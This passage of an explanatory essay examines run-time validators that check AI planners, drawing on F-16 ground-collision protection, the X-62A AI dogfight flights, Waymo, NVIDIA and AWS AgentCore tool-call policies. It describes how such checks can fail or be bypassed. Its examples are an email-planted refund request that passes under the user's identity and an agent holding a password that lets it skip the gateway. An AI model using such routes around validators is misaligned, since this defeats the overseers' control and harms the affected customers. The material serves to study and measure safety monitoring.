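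Bad data can also disable a validator. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes an accident in South Korea in December 2023. The unit that combines GPS with inertial navigation failed in bad weather, and the pilot lost the main flight and navigation instruments. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS. Such a failure could therefore disorient the pilot and disable the protection against disorientation at the same time. An integrity check can keep the system from flying the aircraft on false data, but it can't supply the correct data.

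Other accidents fall outside the rules that the validator enforces. AFRL attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to collisions between aircraft, but Auto GCAS monitors only for collisions with the ground. A successor that covers both passed its flight tests in 2017. It needs position data from the other aircraft, and AFRL reports that no suitable data link was available for regular service. The specification could include a rule against mid-air collisions, but the validator lacked the data to enforce that rule.

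### Four AI pilots in one aircraft

The Air Force has also flown interchangeable AI planners on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose software can make it handle like other aircraft. It was the test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019 (DARPA, 2023). In 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner defeated an experienced pilot in a simulator.

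In December 2022, four AI agents flew the real X-62A within 17 hours, according to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*. The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DARPA's announcement, which SpaceWar reprinted. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that two pilots switched between agents in the air to compare them.

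The aircraft later flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a mistake in that time, so safety had to depend on distance rules and automatic limits.

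Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team had fail-safes and that, according to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. The flights show that one aircraft can accept planners from different developers, but they are much weaker evidence that one validator can keep any of those planners safe. If the fail-safes never had to act, the clean record is evidence that the agents flew safely, but the fail-safes were hardly tested. Frequent interventions would instead be evidence that the fail-safes work and that the agents need them. Even 21 flights without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 13 percent of flights.

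The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical code across 21 test flights. Breaking Defense describes engineers writing safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revising the flight-control software within a day. To the extent that the safety limits changed along with the agents, the flights did not test a single, unchanging validator with several planners.

The public record also lacks the results of the first dogfights, which the programme's manager declined to give Air & Space Forces Magazine because they were classified. Without them, an outsider can't judge how much safety reduced performance, because an agent that avoided every risk and lost every fight would also have a perfect safety record.

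### What the aviation standard asks

Developers of aircraft software traditionally have to demonstrate its safety before it flies by following strict rules for design and testing. This is hard to do for a neural network, or for a commercial product whose maker never followed those rules. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes an alternative called run-time assurance, which lets a developer use such software without first demonstrating its safety this way. Another system keeps the software's behaviour within safe bounds during flight.

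The burden of proof then moves to the validator. According to AI Standards Hub's summary of the scope, the run-time assurance components must meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment calls for. For example, a monitor would need a higher level of assurance if its failure could kill people than if its failure could only delay a delivery. The standard also sets requirements for defining the safe boundaries and determining how much the system covers. Its architecture explicitly allows for commercial off-the-shelf functions, so it is relevant to an operator who buys a planner from somebody else.

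Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose affiliations include the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discuss the reasons for a revision of the standard. The title of the edition they cite covers only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general.

F3269 closely matches the distinction between a planner and a trusted base, but it contains requirements, not results. A company can meet those requirements and still choose a boundary that doesn't cover the accident that eventually happens. For example, a rule for avoiding collisions with the ground doesn't cover mid-air collisions.

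### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a similar division of labour. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how it trains large "teacher" models to drive, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that are fast enough to run in the car. A generative model proposes a trajectory, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies it.

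This describes the design but gives little information about how strong it is. To "verify" a trajectory could mean proving that a fail-safe manoeuvre remains available, as in the reachability methods for cars, which would support a guarantee under stated assumptions. It could also mean scoring the trajectory with another learned model, which would support only a measured error rate.

To judge how well the validator works, an outsider would need to know how many trajectories it rejects, how many of those were safe, and how often a car crashed while following a trajectory it had approved. Ordinary crash statistics don't include these figures. If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, the reason could be the generative model, the validator, or the choice of roads. Running the same simulated journeys with and without the validator would isolate its effect, as far as the simulator is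 realistic. Waymo already tests its driving software in simulation, and removing the validator on public roads would be reckless.

Companies also choose when to disclose this information. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents Waymo's description as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which its cars killed pets. In such a collision, the sensors may have missed the animal, the validator may have predicted its movements wrongly, or there may have been no safe trajectory left. Each cause requires a different fix, and a general description of the architecture isn't enough to identify the cause.

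NVIDIA's driving software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA, runs two systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA, a learned system handles the whole task from sensing to driving, and a safety system built with classical methods provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the software's parts.

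With two systems, the guarantee depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the learned system plans to swerve around a stopped van and the classical system finds that path unsafe. If the classical system can veto any path, the car is as safe as the classical system's checks, whatever the learned system proposes. If an evaluator picks the plan it rates higher, the guarantee also depends on the evaluator. If the classical system takes over only when the learned one reports low confidence, the car will follow an unsafe plan whenever the learned system is wrongly confident in it. "An AI system with a parallel safety stack" could describe any of these arrangements.

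NVIDIA links this software to the car's top award from Euro NCAP, a European crash-safety programme. The award covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, so it doesn't measure how the two systems share control. NVIDIA also has an accredited inspection laboratory where customers can check that they have integrated its safety technology correctly. These checks may catch installation errors, but correctly installed software can still have a poor arbitration rule.

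### Checks on an agent's tool calls

Commercial validators for software agents are newer. AWS made its version generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The product applies Cedar policies to every tool call that passes through its gateway, whichever model made the call.

Once an operator attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks everything by default, and each policy allows a limited exception. An agent can't use a new tool until somebody writes a policy for it, so forgotten tools stay blocked. But an agent that also has a password for the payment service can bypass the gateway, so the gateway doesn't provide complete mediation.

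AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below 500 dollars. The planner sets the amount in the tool call, but it can't fake the user's name, which comes from a login token. However, an agent working for John always carries his token. If an attacker plants a refund request in an email that the agent reads, the request arrives with John's identity attached. The policy permits it as long as the amount is under the limit, because it doesn't check whether John wanted the refund.

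AWS describes the policies as deterministic, which is fair for this example. Operators can now also include a semantic classifier, as a developer describes in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The classifier gives the request a score between 0 and 1, and the policy compares the score with a threshold. The same file can therefore contain a rule on refund amounts and a rule on classifier scores, though the second is only as reliable as the classifier.

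The gateway needs a separate permission to call the classifier, which adds another way for the validator to fail. An operator should remove that permission in a test to see whether requests are blocked or let through. Reddy and colleagues, for example, chose to let calls through when a check crashed.

These documents explain how the product makes decisions, but they aren't evidence of its error rates in use. Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code's classifier are closer to what an operator needs, because they separate misses from false blocks and give the size of each test set.

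### Reading an incident report about an agent

When an agent damages a real system, the outcome alone doesn't show whether a validator failed. The F-16 accidents leave the same uncertainty. For an agent like the refund assistant, the same harm could happen in four ways:

| What the investigation finds | Example | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| No validator in the path | The agent contacted the payment service directly | Network access and passwords |
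| A misconfigured boundary | The policy listed the live payment system as a test copy | The configuration, and the way people check it |
| A permitted action | The agent refunded 499 dollars to a customer who was owed nothing | The rules |
| A miss | The classifier scored a harmful request as safe | The classifier or its threshold |

Only the miss counts towards the classifier's error rate. In the other three cases, the validator could be working as its developers intended, and a company could truthfully report that it made no errors even though the customer lost money. An incident report that gives only the validator's decision is therefore incomplete, because readers also need to know which systems the agent could reach and which policy was in force.

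A different planner might not have caused the incident, but replacing the planner fixes none of the four faults, so the next model may exploit them too, possibly more efficiently.

Incident reports also can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. A company that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents are safer. An incident that breaks something is easier to notice than a secret copied to the wrong place, and companies decide how much to publish about either. A rising number of reports may mean more failures, more agents in use or better detection.

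### What an operator can count

Unlike the public, an operator can see every decision the gateway makes. But estimating missed violations takes far more work than estimating false blocks. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls in a month and the validator blocks 2,000 of them. Reviewers check 100 blocked calls at random and find that 90 were harmless, which suggests about 1,800 false blocks in total. They also check 200 of the 98,000 allowed calls at random and find no violations. At 95 percent confidence, the allowed calls could still include nearly 1,500 violations. To rule out even ten, the reviewers would have to check about 25,000 calls without finding one.

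Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on calls that could do serious harm, such as large payments. This tells them more about the serious violations the validator missed, but less about how many it missed in total. Reviewers also have to recognise a violation, which may require checking other records, since a refund to the wrong customer looks ordinary until somebody compares it with the order.

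Before letting a validator block calls, an operator can have it record its decisions while allowing every call. The record gives the total number of calls checked, which is needed to calculate block rates, and shows many of the calls the validator would wrongly block. However, the agent is unprotected during this period, and the record can't show how it will respond to refusals because no calls are refused.

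A validator's effect is easier to measure with software agents than with fighter pilots. An operator can give the same tasks to two copies of an agent, one with the validator and one without, in a sealed copy of the tools where neither can cause real damage. Repeating the tasks several times separates the validator's effect from the agent's normal variation. The operator can rerun the test overnight after changing the planner, whereas the Air Force needed six years of flying to count its first ten saved aircraft.
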